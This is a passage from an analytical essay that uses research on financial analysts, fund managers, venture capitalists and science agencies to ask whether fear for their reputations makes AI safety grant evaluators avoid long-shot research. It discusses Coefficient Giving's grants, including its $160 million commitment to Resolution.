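Jung, Lu and Wu (2019), in *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?*, made an even closer comparison, between analysts who came third and fourth in their industry in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual rankings from 2001 to 2014. Investors vote on the rankings, and the top three analysts in each industry become "all-stars". Scores usually ran from 0 to 40, and third and fourth place differed by only about 1.6 points on average. Analysts didn't know their scores in advance, so among the closest pairs, luck largely determined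 who became an all-star.

The new all-stars made bolder but less accurate forecasts. In one comparison of close pairs, their errors were about 11 cents per share larger, compared with a typical error of 50 to 60 cents. Their forecasts were also about 17 cents more optimistic. Jung and colleagues think the award allowed them to exaggerate, since optimistic research encourages clients to buy shares, which earns the analyst's firm commissions. The loss of accuracy didn't obviously hurt them. The next year, 56% of the third-place analysts were still in the top three, while only 37% of the fourth-place analysts had moved into it.

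The later journal version, *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?*, no longer includes the boldness and accuracy results among its main findings, so they deserve less weight. It keeps the finding on optimism and adds that winners got better treatment on companies' earnings calls and had better careers. It concludes that winning an award probably makes finance professionals "more, rather than less, strategic".

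This complicates the case for protecting evaluators' reputations. If fear had been stopping analysts from using good information, relieving it should have made their forecasts more accurate, but in the 2019 results they became less accurate. AI safety evaluators earn no commissions, so they don't face the same temptation, but friends in the field, favourite theories and former colleagues who need money could still bias them. A funder that makes its evaluators feel secure can expect more unusual grants, but it will still need a way to tell whether those grants are good.

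### Taking risks to catch up

Fund managers who are losing sometimes become less cautious. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) compared how much the returns of 334 American growth funds varied early and late in each year from 1976 to 1991. They found that funds with poor returns by midyear increased their risk more than funds that were ahead.

Investors move money into the year's best mutual funds faster than they pull it out of the worst, so a fund that is behind has more to gain from a lucky bet than to lose from an unlucky one. In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1997), Chevalier and Ellison estimated how inflows depended on performance for American growth funds between 1982 and 1992, and worked out when a fund would gain by taking more risk. They compared the shares each fund held in September and December, and found that funds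 changed their risk in the direction that would be expected to bring in more money.

New funds gain or lose the most from their returns. In Chevalier and Ellison's 1999 data, an extra percentage point of return raised the next year's growth by about 7 percentage points for funds less than two years old and about 2 for funds more than nine years old. For an evaluator who wants to attract donors, this incentive is probably a closer parallel than the threat of dismissal, because the reward for early success is control of more money.

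But the evidence for late-year gambling is mixed. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the comparison with daily instead of monthly returns and found no sign that losing funds took more risk than winning funds. Busse attributed much of the earlier result to a statistical bias in the monthly figures. Chevalier and Ellison's 1997 test is less open to this criticism because it used the funds' holdings.

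Experiments and data on analysts give the idea some further support. Jung and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler in which people learned how their investments ranked against those of other participants. Participants who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, like a long-shot grant. Those who were ahead preferred assets that usually do fairly well but occasionally do very badly, which is closer to a safe grant. Rank had this effect even when it brought no extra money. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Between 1991 and 2007, analysts who were behind partway through a period were more likely to make bolder forecasts for the rest of it, especially if they were inexperienced.

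As the threshold model predicted, inexperienced people can be very cautious while their record is acceptable and reckless once it isn't. This isn't very encouraging for alignment research, because someone desperate only needs a long shot that looks as if it could produce a spectacular success before the next review, and most theoretical work doesn't look that way.

### How venture capitalists live with failure

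Venture capitalists invest in young companies and expect most to disappoint. Open Philanthropy used them as a model when it adopted hits-based giving. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) looked at American start-ups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but those few produced about half the total gross return. Kerr and his colleagues also found that the scores one successful venture firm gave its investments at the outset were barely correlated with how the companies eventually did.

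At those odds, a fund that invested in 30 companies at random would have a 16% chance (0.94³⁰) of picking none of the top 6%. Investors accept this risk partly because they receive one combined return from the whole fund, so one successful company can make up for a dozen failures.

Even so, young venture firms give up some value for their reputations. A venture firm has to raise a new fund every few years, and its most convincing evidence is a company that has gone public, meaning it has sold shares on the stock market. In *Grandstanding in the Venture Capital Industry*, Gompers (1996) studied 433 venture-backed companies that went public between 1978 and 1987. Those backed by young venture firms went public about two years younger than those backed by established firms. The young firms had also spent about 14 months less on the companies' boards, and they tended to time the share sale to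 help raise their next fund.

Going public early was expensive. Share prices rose on the first day by about 14% for companies backed by young venture firms and 7% for the rest, so companies with young backers had sold their shares further below what buyers would pay. Part of the gap may arise because buyers demand a bigger discount when they have never heard of the venture firm. But the early timing is hard to explain without reputation. The young firms were still making risky investments, and the need to show a success mainly affected how long they waited to take companies public.

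*Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* finds a similar preference for speed among mutual fund managers, using a model and American data. Short-term strategies show sooner whether a manager has skill. This benefits new managers because the skilled ones can attract money quickly and the unskilled ones can leave. Experienced managers with proven skill can choose investments that take longer to pay off.

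Companies seem to innovate more when their investors tolerate failure. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, measured a venture firm's tolerance by how long it had kept funding companies that eventually failed. Companies with more tolerant backers later produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The effect was larger for companies that had faced a high risk of failure. In an earlier version of the paper, Tian and Wang also found that young venture firms were less tolerant, and attributed this to shortages of capital and venture capitalists' concern for their careers.

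All the companies in that sample eventually went public, so the results don't measure how much patient investors lost on companies that never recovered. Patient investors may also be better at choosing inventive companies. Tian and Wang ran several tests to rule this out, but they couldn't assign investors to companies at random. Their findings are good evidence that tolerance can help a promising company survive a bad period, but weaker evidence about how much failure an investor should accept overall.

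### What applies to alignment grants

Venture capitalists eventually find out whose investments succeeded. Most venture funds last about ten years, by which time the companies have usually gone public, been sold or failed. Even before that, new investors put a price on a company each time it raises money. Alignment research, by contrast, has no agreed measure of success. If Resolution proved a guarantee about a simplified learning algorithm, and AI systems were behaving well ten years later, experts could still disagree about whether the proof had contributed.

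Venture capitalists and grant evaluators also have very different personal rewards. Partners in a venture firm typically keep about 20% of the fund's profits and don't have to repay its losses. For a partner, a 5% chance of earning $20 million from a successful company is worth $1 million on average, which can make up for a lot of risk to their job. Evaluators don't receive a share of the profits when a grant succeeds. Most of them care about the good a grant does for its own sake, and an unselfish evaluator may care about all of it instead of a fifth. But if they lose their position after a series of failures, they have no payout from an earlier success to make up for it.

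Venture investors usually commit their money for the life of the fund, so they can't withdraw it after the first few failures, as most donors can. Some venture firms also let a single partner approve a deal, which few donors would accept without a similar record of results. A foundation that copies venture capitalists' tolerance for failure without their prices, profit shares or long commitments leaves out part of what makes that tolerance work.

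The threat of dismissal probably matters less in AI safety than in fund management. Chevalier and Ellison's explanation for terminations depends on many people waiting for a small number of jobs, but experienced AI safety evaluators are scarce. Newcomers who advise outside donors are easier to replace, so the study of young fund managers is a reasonable guide to the direction of their bias, though not to its size.

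The penalty for being both unusual and unsuccessful is more worrying. A mutual fund manager with an unorthodox portfolio beats the market in some years and trails it in others, while an evaluator who backs a long-shot agenda may go years without results. But fund managers have a well-defined average portfolio to stay close to, whereas AI safety evaluators disagree about what a normal portfolio would be. Observers may not notice when an evaluator departs from the norm, unless the norm is whatever Coefficient Giving funds.

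The venture firms Gompers studied may be the closest parallel. They needed to establish a record and impress investors by a certain date, so they took their companies public early. Evaluators who hope to advise Anthropic's employees have a similar deadline in spring 2027, when the shares become available. They can still fund ambitious research before then, but they have a reason to choose projects that will have something to announce by the time the donors are ready.

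## What science agencies fund, and whether reputation explains it

Science agencies resemble AI safety funders more than investment firms do, because they also pay for research whose value may be unclear for years. Many scientists believe that agencies avoid risky work. In an essay on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Stephan and Franzoni (2023) say the evidence suggests this is true, but that it is hard to test because outsiders can study only the proposals that won funding and have no direct measure of how risky a proposal was.

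Researchers therefore use substitutes, most often novelty, meaning how unusual a project's combination of topics or sources is. Novel projects often, but not always, have a high risk of failure. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give the example of Marshall and Warren, who proposed in 1984 that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. This contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly easy to check.

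### A blind test of novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in an American medical school's grant competition, which drew 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and applicants didn't know who was evaluating them. To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in a published paper.

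The most novel proposal would be expected to score about 2.7 points lower than an otherwise similar proposal with the least novelty, a large penalty roughly equal to the standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

This estimate is less certain than the random assignment suggests. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they adjusted for its topic, length and figures, the applicant's publications and several other things. Without any adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that the adjusted figure is the right one, partly because adding more adjustments generally made the penalty larger. But they had the necessary data for only 689 scores, or roughly 50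 proposals at about 14 scores each, which is a small sample for so many adjustments. They also couldn't rule out that the most novel proposals were less promising.

The result on expertise is much firmer because evaluators were assigned at random. Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away, probably because experts notice more flaws. An AI safety funder that hires mathematicians to judge mathematical agendas should get better-informed reviews, but perhaps also harsher ones.

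### Risky grants at renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied renewals of the R01, the NIH's standard grant to an individual scientist. An R01 lasts for a fixed period, after which the scientist can compete to renew it. The data cover 103,164 of these periods between 1980 and 2015, and the NIH renewed about 45% of them.

Azoulay and Greenblatt used four signs in the papers each grant produced to infer how much risk the scientist had taken. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, after adjusting for the scientist's age and record, the institution, the review panel and other factors.

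| Sign of risk taking | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 |
| Papers that later researchers cite without citing the earlier work behind them | 11.1 |
| Topics new to the scientist | 6.9 |
| Topics that nobody else funded through the same panel was studying | 4.0 |

On most of these measures, the penalty was larger for new investigators. It seems to have been smaller for members of the US National Academy of Sciences, though there were too few of them to be sure. This fits Holmstrom's prediction that a single result matters more when someone's record is short, but here the short record is the researcher's rather than the funder's. NIH panels were judging scientists by their results, much as donors judge evaluators, and may have had the same trouble telling a sensible gamble from poor work.

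Azoulay and Greenblatt also define risk taking as a choice made in advance but have to infer it from papers that came out later. A grant that produced one excellent paper and one uncited paper might have funded a bold project, or it might have funded a mixed performance that deserved some of the penalty. This objection applies less to changes of topic. Scientists whose original proposals had departed furthest from their earlier work still faced a similar penalty for changing topics, even though an NIH panel had approved those proposals.

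All the grants in the sample had won funding at least once. If panels reject the riskiest proposals at the start, these figures understate the full penalty.

Penalizing risk isn't necessarily a mistake. Azoulay and Greenblatt reasoned that if panels held risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants they renewed should turn out better than the others. Patents did cite papers from those grants more often, although the result for the measure based on citation gaps reversed after an adjustment for the scientist's earlier productivity. This is suggestive, but a few spectacular successes can raise an average a lot, and the result doesn't show how good the risky grants that panels narrowly rejected were.

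Novelty, by contrast, improved a grant's chances of renewal by about as much as risk taking reduced them. This study measured novelty differently from the medical school experiment, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a pair of keywords as novel if it had first appeared in the previous three years, while Boudreau and colleagues counted only pairs that had never appeared before. Reviewers may like ideas that have recently begun to catch on and distrust those that nobody has tried. If AI safety evaluators are similar, a new agenda will have the most trouble getting its first grant, when the money probably matters most.

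### Europe, Switzerland and Japan

The European Union founded the European Research Council in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" science, and the council reminds its panels of this mission. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, analysed about 8,700 applications from its first seven years. They looked for applicants who had recently published a paper among the most novel 1% in its field, judged by whether it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. (The version published in 2025, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, has "novel" in its title instead of "risky", which better describes what they measured.)

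The raw success rates showed no strong bias against applicants with highly novel papers. But these applicants were more likely than others to have written a very highly cited paper, and applicants with such a paper succeeded about twice as often as the average. Among applicants with similar citation records, those with highly novel papers did worse. The estimate implies that someone who would otherwise have a 10% chance of a grant, close to the overall success rate, would have a chance of about 7%. The penalty was larger for people early in their careers, and being highly cited reduced it at most slightly.

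Each panel reviewed 100 to 200 applications in the first round, so it probably relied on quick signs of quality, such as citations and publication in prestigious journals. Novel papers tend to do badly on both at first. But the penalty was about as large in the second round, when panels had fewer applications and could read full proposals and outside reviews, so haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One panel member warned people not to be fooled by the "high risk, high gain" slogan and added, "do not forget the feasibility aspects".

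Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, found a similar pattern in Sinergia, a Swiss programme for teams attempting breakthrough research. It received 255 applications between 2008 and 2012 and funded 114. Scientists with a record of novel papers were more likely to apply, so the risk of rejection apparently hadn't deterred them. But their teams received lower scores and were less likely to win funding. Ayoubi and Pezzoni later pointed out that the study hadn't shown whether the panels were wrong. The Swiss funder has since told applicants and reviewers more explicitly that it requires novelty.

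Other countries' results are less clear. Veugelers and colleagues cite a study of French programmes for new research areas, in which scientists who did novel work were more likely to apply but no more likely to win. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) describes a Japanese study that compared competitive grants with money that institutions distribute internally. Projects with competitive grants were more novel on average, but this held only for high-status scientists, and low-status scientists' projects were less novel when funded this way.

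*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a review of 105 studies which concluded that bias against innovative work was the best-documented effect of grant peer review. The bias is probably real for very unusual work, especially by newcomers. Its size is much less certain, and it may disappear or reverse for ideas that are only fairly new.

### Caution among anonymous reviewers

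If science agencies are too cautious, career concerns don't explain their reviewers' behaviour well. Panel reviewers are usually scientists with jobs elsewhere. The public doesn't know which proposals they supported, and they gain very little if a grant succeeds. Müller, who has spent almost four decades as an applicant, coordinator and panel member, writes in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) that reviewing is badly paid or unpaid and does little for anyone's career. Yet in Müller's experience, panels favour projects whose applicants can promise results in advance.

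Müller offers no data, but the medical school experiment provides some. Its evaluators worked alone and were anonymous to the applicants and to one another. They had almost no reputation at stake, but they still appear to have marked down the most novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues also checked whether evaluators were protecting their own interests, for example whether senior evaluators scored research close to their own differently, and found no sign of it. If the novelty penalty is real, most of it must come from something other than fear of looking foolish.

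Members of real panels know one another, so a reviewer who champions a strange proposal may look naive in front of colleagues who will later review their papers or write references for their students. This could lead reviewers to herd to protect their reputations, without the public ever seeing it. Wang cites research on a large set of panels in which discussion moved about one in ten applications across a likely funding line, more often below it than above it. Azoulay and Greenblatt also cite research suggesting that reviewers lower their scores after hearing criticism more readily than they raise them after hearing praise. But reviewers would do the same if they were learning about real flaws from their colleagues.

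Boudreau and colleagues prefer an explanation based on unfamiliarity. Experts understand a new proposal by comparing it with what they know, which works badly when the proposal is unlike anything they have seen. In a separate 2023 paper that Wang summarises, Franzoni and Stephan argue that reviewers treat uncertainty as a defect. They also distinguish several reasons a project might disappoint. The hypothesis may be false, the team may be unable to carry out the work, a rival may publish first, or other scientists may not care about the result. Better planning can help with some of these, but it can't make a false hypothesis true. A reviewer who doesn't separate them may blame a team for uncertainty inherent in the question. In alignment research, for example, a team can't show in advance that the theorem it hopes to prove is true.

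Agencies usually rank proposals by their average score, which may put long shots at a further disadvantage. Suppose three reviewers each give an incremental proposal 7 out of 10, while a long shot gets 10, 6 and 4. The long shot averages 6.7 and loses. Averaging treats the step from 4 to 7 as equal to the step from 7 to 10, and a ten-point scale can't show that one project's success would be worth 40 times as much as another's. This scoring method therefore discards some of the most useful information for a funder committed to hits-based giving.

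How much this matters depends on whether reviewers disagree more about unusual work, and the evidence is mixed. Wang describes an experiment in which 605 experienced reviewers scored mock reviews, and their scores varied more for reviews that described riskier projects. According to an abstract from the Peer Review Congress, apparently about the same or a closely related experiment, reviewers' assessments of risk dominate their overall judgement. But the medical school's evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, and Wang cites a study of 49 journals with a similar result. Averaging may therefore do more harm to projects that look likely to fail than to projects that are merely new.

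Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, also blame simple averages of reviewers' scores for some of the agencies' conservatism. They asked active biomedical researchers to choose between proposals, and the researchers' preferences differed from the agencies' practice. But averages have the large advantage of cancelling out individual reviewers' mistakes. Anyone who wants to give more weight to a single enthusiastic reviewer, as golden tickets do, has to show that this reviewer knows something the others don't.

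Tight budgets can make a funder more cautious even if no reviewer changes their mind. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 90% chance of liking an incremental proposal and a 70% chance of liking a risky one. If two supporters are enough, the incremental proposal has a 97% chance of funding and the risky one 78%. If money is so short that a proposal needs all three, the chances fall to 73% and 34%. The NIH funded only 16% of applications for new R01 grants in 2015, so one doubtful reviewer could easily have kept a proposal from being funded.

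Some good work probably misses out as a result. Wang describes how one NIH institute used extra money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act to support 165 grants that would normally have fallen below its cut-off. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above the cut-off. The comparison shows that the institute gave up little by going further down its list, but not that the additional projects were riskier.

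Tight budgets probably explain less of any caution among AI safety funders than among science agencies, because the largest AI safety funders are shorter of staff time than of money. Evaluators' unfamiliarity with the research could easily explain more, because the funders' few evaluators have to assess work ranging from policy briefings to learning theory.

### Political pressure and agency staff

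Reviewers advise, but agency officials design the programmes and have to justify them to politicians. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that these officials may want to show steady successes instead of many failures and an occasional triumph. Officials may also worry about association risk, since politicians can ridicule an odd-sounding grant.

Azoulay and Greenblatt don't test this explanation, and their results would look much the same if panels simply disliked uncertainty. The penalty for risk taking stayed fairly stable over 35 years, even though political pressure on the NIH presumably rose and fell in that time. That is a weak reason to doubt that politics is the main cause.

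The NIH has special awards for high-risk research, but it spends relatively little on them. In 2021 it made 106 of these awards, and their total value was equivalent to about 1.8% of the money it awarded through R01-type grants. An agency might keep such a programme small because it feared failure or because it thought its ordinary grants were a better use of money.

One could isolate the effect of reputation by comparing officials who face the same proposals but would receive different amounts of blame for a failure. For instance, an agency could publish the responsible official's name for a random half of its grants. The nearest evidence in this literature comes from a US National Science Foundation programme for high-risk research, in which staff chose projects without outside reviewers. A 2013 evaluation by Wagner and Alexander, summarised by Veugelers and colleagues, found that staff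 routinely spent only a small share of the available money, although a number of the funded projects had transformative results.

Career concerns would predict this. The staff had plenty of discretion but mostly declined to use it when they had no panel to share the blame, like Holmstrom's risk-averse manager who claims that there is nothing worth funding. But they may also have been short of time, received few good proposals, or preferred to spend the money on ordinary grants. Personal responsibility also doesn't always make people cautious. Programme directors at ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, choose projects themselves too, and they tend to favour proposals that divide reviewers.

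### The Howard Hughes comparison

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biomedical research, gives scientists much more time and freedom than most agencies do. It supports them for seven years, tolerates early failure and puts less weight on preliminary data, which applicants for other grants often need to show that a project will work. In 2011 Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH funding.

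According to a summary by Veugelers and colleagues, the Howard Hughes investigators produced more highly cited papers, but also more papers that attracted little attention. They also used more novel keywords, a sign that they were exploring new topics. If the institute had merely picked better scientists, one would expect more hits and fewer flops. The increase in both suggests that its investigators were taking bigger risks.

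The study doesn't prove that the institute's terms caused this. The institute chooses its investigators carefully, and may look for people who already like taking risks or whose work is about to succeed. A good selection panel might notice large differences in ambition between scientists with the same publications, which statistical matching would miss. Even if the funding did change how the investigators worked, the study can't separate the effects of the longer term, the greater freedom and the lack of pressure for early results.

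The European Research Council's grants give reason to doubt that money and time are enough. They last up to five years and can be worth €2.5 million, but Veugelers and colleagues found no significant increase in highly novel work among established scientists who won one. Early-career winners did more novel work than applicants who narrowly missed out, partly because the unsuccessful applicants became less adventurous, perhaps having concluded that panels don't reward risk. But five years may be too short to see a grant's full effect, particularly when the scientist is starting a new line of research.

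The Howard Hughes scheme mainly changed the incentives of researchers, who could fail for a while without losing their funding. It is weak evidence about whether evaluators would choose bolder projects if they too had less to fear. At an AI safety funder, a seven-year grant protects the researchers from having to show early results, but not the evaluator who recommended it. Unless the donor is equally patient with the evaluator, the evaluator's safest choice would be to give the grant to people who were going to produce papers quickly anyway.

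## What AI safety funders say and what they have funded

In May 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious research that hadn't worked out, and said that job and funding incentives were biased against such ambition. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, because many are at AI companies that push staff toward the companies' current problems, but disagreed about funding. Max Nadeau, who makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, replied that he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the past year for mathematical work aimed at "higher-assurance safety".

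Braun later qualified his complaint, saying that he didn't know whether grantmakers could fix the problem and that he would say the same of almost any research field. Ambitious projects are hard to evaluate because they often lack short-term milestones and come from people without an obvious track record. He thought Coefficient was trying to overcome this.

The exchange took place on LessWrong, where many readers are AI safety researchers. People there pressed Nadeau to fund more ambitious work, and nobody complained that Coefficient had wasted money on theorems that led nowhere. Shlegeris even thought LessWrong's readers were too credulous about new, ambitious ideas. An evaluator who cares what these peers think has a reason to back long shots, so any pressure toward caution probably comes from donors, managers or future employers.

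### What $40 million can show

Nadeau counted research as ambitious if it was technical, used mathematical methods, and came from people who were trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the LessWrong literature well. He said other definitions were reasonable. His definition leaves out long shots that aren't mathematical, such as Steven Byrnes's research on how to make an AI safe if it works like a human brain. It may also include some incremental work, such as a modest improvement to a known theorem.

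Nadeau suggested that the $40 million sum put a rough upper bound on the strength of the incentives against ambition, though he didn't think it settled the question. It does show that evaluators can get some such grants approved. But nobody can work out the size of any bias without knowing how much evaluators would have spent if they had ignored their reputations. The shortfall was $10 million if they would have spent $50 million, but $160 million if they would have spent $200 million.

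In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) put the technical team's grants at $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises fellowships with the team, gives more than $150 million for 2025. Coefficient was therefore spending about as much on mathematical work alone as its technical team had granted in total in 2024.

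$40 million is 27% to 29% of the 2025 totals. The true share is probably lower, because Coefficient's spending was growing fast, Nadeau's twelve months ran into 2026, and he said that many of the grants were only a few months old. If the team approved $250 million over those twelve months, for example, the share was 16%. Even 16% is a far larger share than the US National Institutes of Health spends on its special awards for high-risk research, although "mathematical" and "high-risk" are different categories.

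### The year of benchmarks

Coefficient's grants from 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, give a very different impression. In October of that year, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in technical grants in the funder's public database, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Technical grants for other work had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The analysis raised the concern that this testing would reveal when dangerous AI systems had arrived without helping anyone make them safe.

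The analysis took a few hours, and its author classified most grants by their names alone and warned that there were errors. The database was also incomplete. If Mendel's $40 million for 2024 covers the same kinds of grants, the database left out about $12 million. The share of the full total going to evaluations and benchmarks would then be between 48% (if none of the missing money went to them) and 78% (if all of it did).

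Most of the evaluation money came from one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Because a single decision to issue a call leads to many similar grants, the 68% is weaker evidence of a general preference than if evaluators had repeatedly chosen benchmarks over theory. Concern for reputation could explain the decision to issue this call, because benchmarks are easy to defend, but the staff may also have believed that the world urgently needed better tests.

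The next big call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, was broader and closed in April 2025. Applicants needed to submit only 300 words at first, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. It encouraged even people who had barely thought about the topics to apply. Mendel helped write the parts on theory and on interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models.

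The fall in other technical grants since 2022 needs a separate explanation. Habryka said that Moskovitz became more concerned about reputation around late 2023, but more than a third of the fall had happened by the end of that year. The staff shortage that Favaloro described fits the timing at least as well, because it had lasted a year or two when he set up a new team to supplement one colleague's work.

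### Theory before 2026

Mathematical alignment research had lost much of its prominence well before then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had concentrated on agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, says MIRI looked for problems that would remain unsolved even if alignment were far simpler. The work wasn't meant to have direct applications, which made it very hard for evaluators to show donors progress.

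According to the same history, the field began to move toward more practical, experimental work around the time that OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in AI safety. It attributes much of the shift to the researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that people might build very capable AI from existing methods without first learning anything fundamental about intelligence. That prediction has held up well, so researchers had a good intellectual reason to leave agent foundations, whatever funders thought of it. But the new arguments and the new money arrived at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

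Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on theoretical problems. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million for ARC over two years, following earlier support in March 2022, according to a grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. The grant was about 2% of that year's technical funding outside evaluations, and small compared with the more than $30 million that FAR.AI raised from several funders in 2025. But employing a few theorists costs much less than running a large laboratory, so a small grant doesn't necessarily mean that the funder had little confidence in them.

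ARC's founder, Christiano, was also unusually well known. If ARC's research failed, an evaluator could point out that he was an obvious person to back. Evaluators worried about their careers might therefore back some long shots while rejecting equally good ones from unknown researchers. But a strong record is also evidence that someone will do good work. To separate these two reasons for favoring known researchers, a funder could ask experts to score proposals with the names removed, then check whether evaluators needed a higher score before they would back an unknown applicant.

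### $160 million for Resolution

Resolution, which had existed only since June, announced its grant from Coefficient about two months after the exchange on LessWrong. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported it in the week of 10 July. Nadeau's $40 million almost certainly doesn't include this grant, which was about as large as the total Coefficient's technical team gave in 2025.

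Coefficient's funding of Resolution is the best single piece of evidence that a major funder will back an agenda that may well fail. Coefficient was Resolution's only funder at the start. Evaluators who mainly wanted to avoid blame would have had good reason to wait for another respected funder or to begin with a much smaller amount.

Several things made the grant easier to defend than a typical long shot. The founders had run a government research programme. They also said they would count evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result, so the project could fail to solve the problem and still have something to report. And they argued that the odds of success had improved because AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and because researchers have more ways to check a theoretical result than an experimental one. If they are right, Resolution may have results much sooner than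 earlier theorists did.

The grant is also only one decision, and a funder could make one well-known bet on theory while still rejecting most of the small, unusual proposals it receives. The grant equals 16% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, or 11% without the conditional part, and Resolution will probably spend it over several years.

Other funders have made smaller commitments to unusual research. OpenAI said it gave money to Britain's Alignment Project partly to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading AI companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the programme's first awards, which average at most £450,000 each. With awards of that size, an official can expect some failures without having to explain any one of them at length.

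### Do funders think long shots are worth more?

As with science agencies, the most direct test would vary how much blame evaluators face for the same proposals. Under most other explanations for a cautious portfolio, the level of blame shouldn't affect their decisions. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a test, so the available evidence is less direct.

Evaluators may simply doubt that most long shots have a high expected value, as Shlegeris does. He was glad that people had tried ARC's approach, given what they knew when they started. But he thought that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, had probably been bad for the field because it occupied people who could have done something better. He also thought its ambitious atmosphere had made the research worse. When Braun named agent foundations and the theory of deep learning as promising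 long shots, Shlegeris said he wasn't excited about encouraging more people to work on either.

Braun guessed that they disagreed mainly about how much more valuable ambitious work is than incremental work. If so, they would disagree about what to fund even if neither cared about reputation. Shlegeris has some reason to think well of existing funders, because Coefficient's evaluators recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. But he gave specific reasons for his doubts, and other researchers share some of them. One commenter said ambition often makes research worse, because it leads people to ignore interesting questions they don't yet know how to scale up.

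The confidential estimates that could expose reputational herding would also show whether evaluators reject long shots because they doubt them or because they fear blame. Evaluators who doubt long shots will give them low estimates, while those who fear blame will sometimes reject a proposal that they rated above the ones they recommended. Coefficient already records forecasts for the grants its evaluators recommend, but a test would also need estimates for the proposals they reject. No funder appears to have published a comparison of the two.

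Expecting fast AI progress could also make quick results more valuable. In the earlier example, a safe grant was worth 0.8 units on average and a long shot 2. Suppose the safe grant produces results within a year, while the long shot takes eight years and is useless if very powerful AI arrives first. If the chance of that is 60%, the long shot is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 units, the same as the safe grant. An evaluator who thought the chance was higher should choose the safe grant even if the decision were anonymous.

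Evaluators' forecasts could help test whether short timelines or reputation explains a preference for safe, incremental research. If short timelines are the cause, evaluators who come to expect powerful AI sooner should move toward faster research, even if their jobs are secure. If reputation is the cause, their choices should depend more on when their next budget review is than on when they expect powerful AI. The test would require several years of evaluators' forecasts and grants, which nobody seems to have published together.

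Short timelines don't always favour incremental work. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within the next few years and treats this as a reason to spend heavily on theory now. Short timelines explain a preference for benchmarks only if evaluators also believe that theory can't progress fast enough, and AI systems that can do mathematics make that harder to believe.

A change at Google DeepMind shows that researchers can become less ambitious without pressure from grantmakers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the company's mechanistic interpretability team said that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that seemed directly useful for making AI go well, and that it wanted to measure its progress with experiments. The researchers' concern for their own reputations, or a preference for practical results at the company, may have influenced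 the change. If several external funders had made the same change, observers might easily have attributed it to their donors.

### Who can judge the work, and who has time

Another participant in the LessWrong exchange, who said they had been around a lot of grantmaking, thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate ambitious proposals. Those people tend to have strong opinions and to prefer doing their own research. If this is true, an evaluator may turn down a theoretical agenda because they can't tell whether it is any good.

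A funder could test this by hiring an expert without changing anyone's incentives. Coefficient did something close to this when it hired Mendel, who had spent most of his time on unusual mathematical ideas before he became a grantmaker. A colleague wrote in a comment on Mendel's post that without him, Coefficient's interpretability and theory grants would have been fewer and less valuable. Mendel attracted better proposals, evaluated them faster, was better at telling good ones from bad, and was more comfortable defending them.

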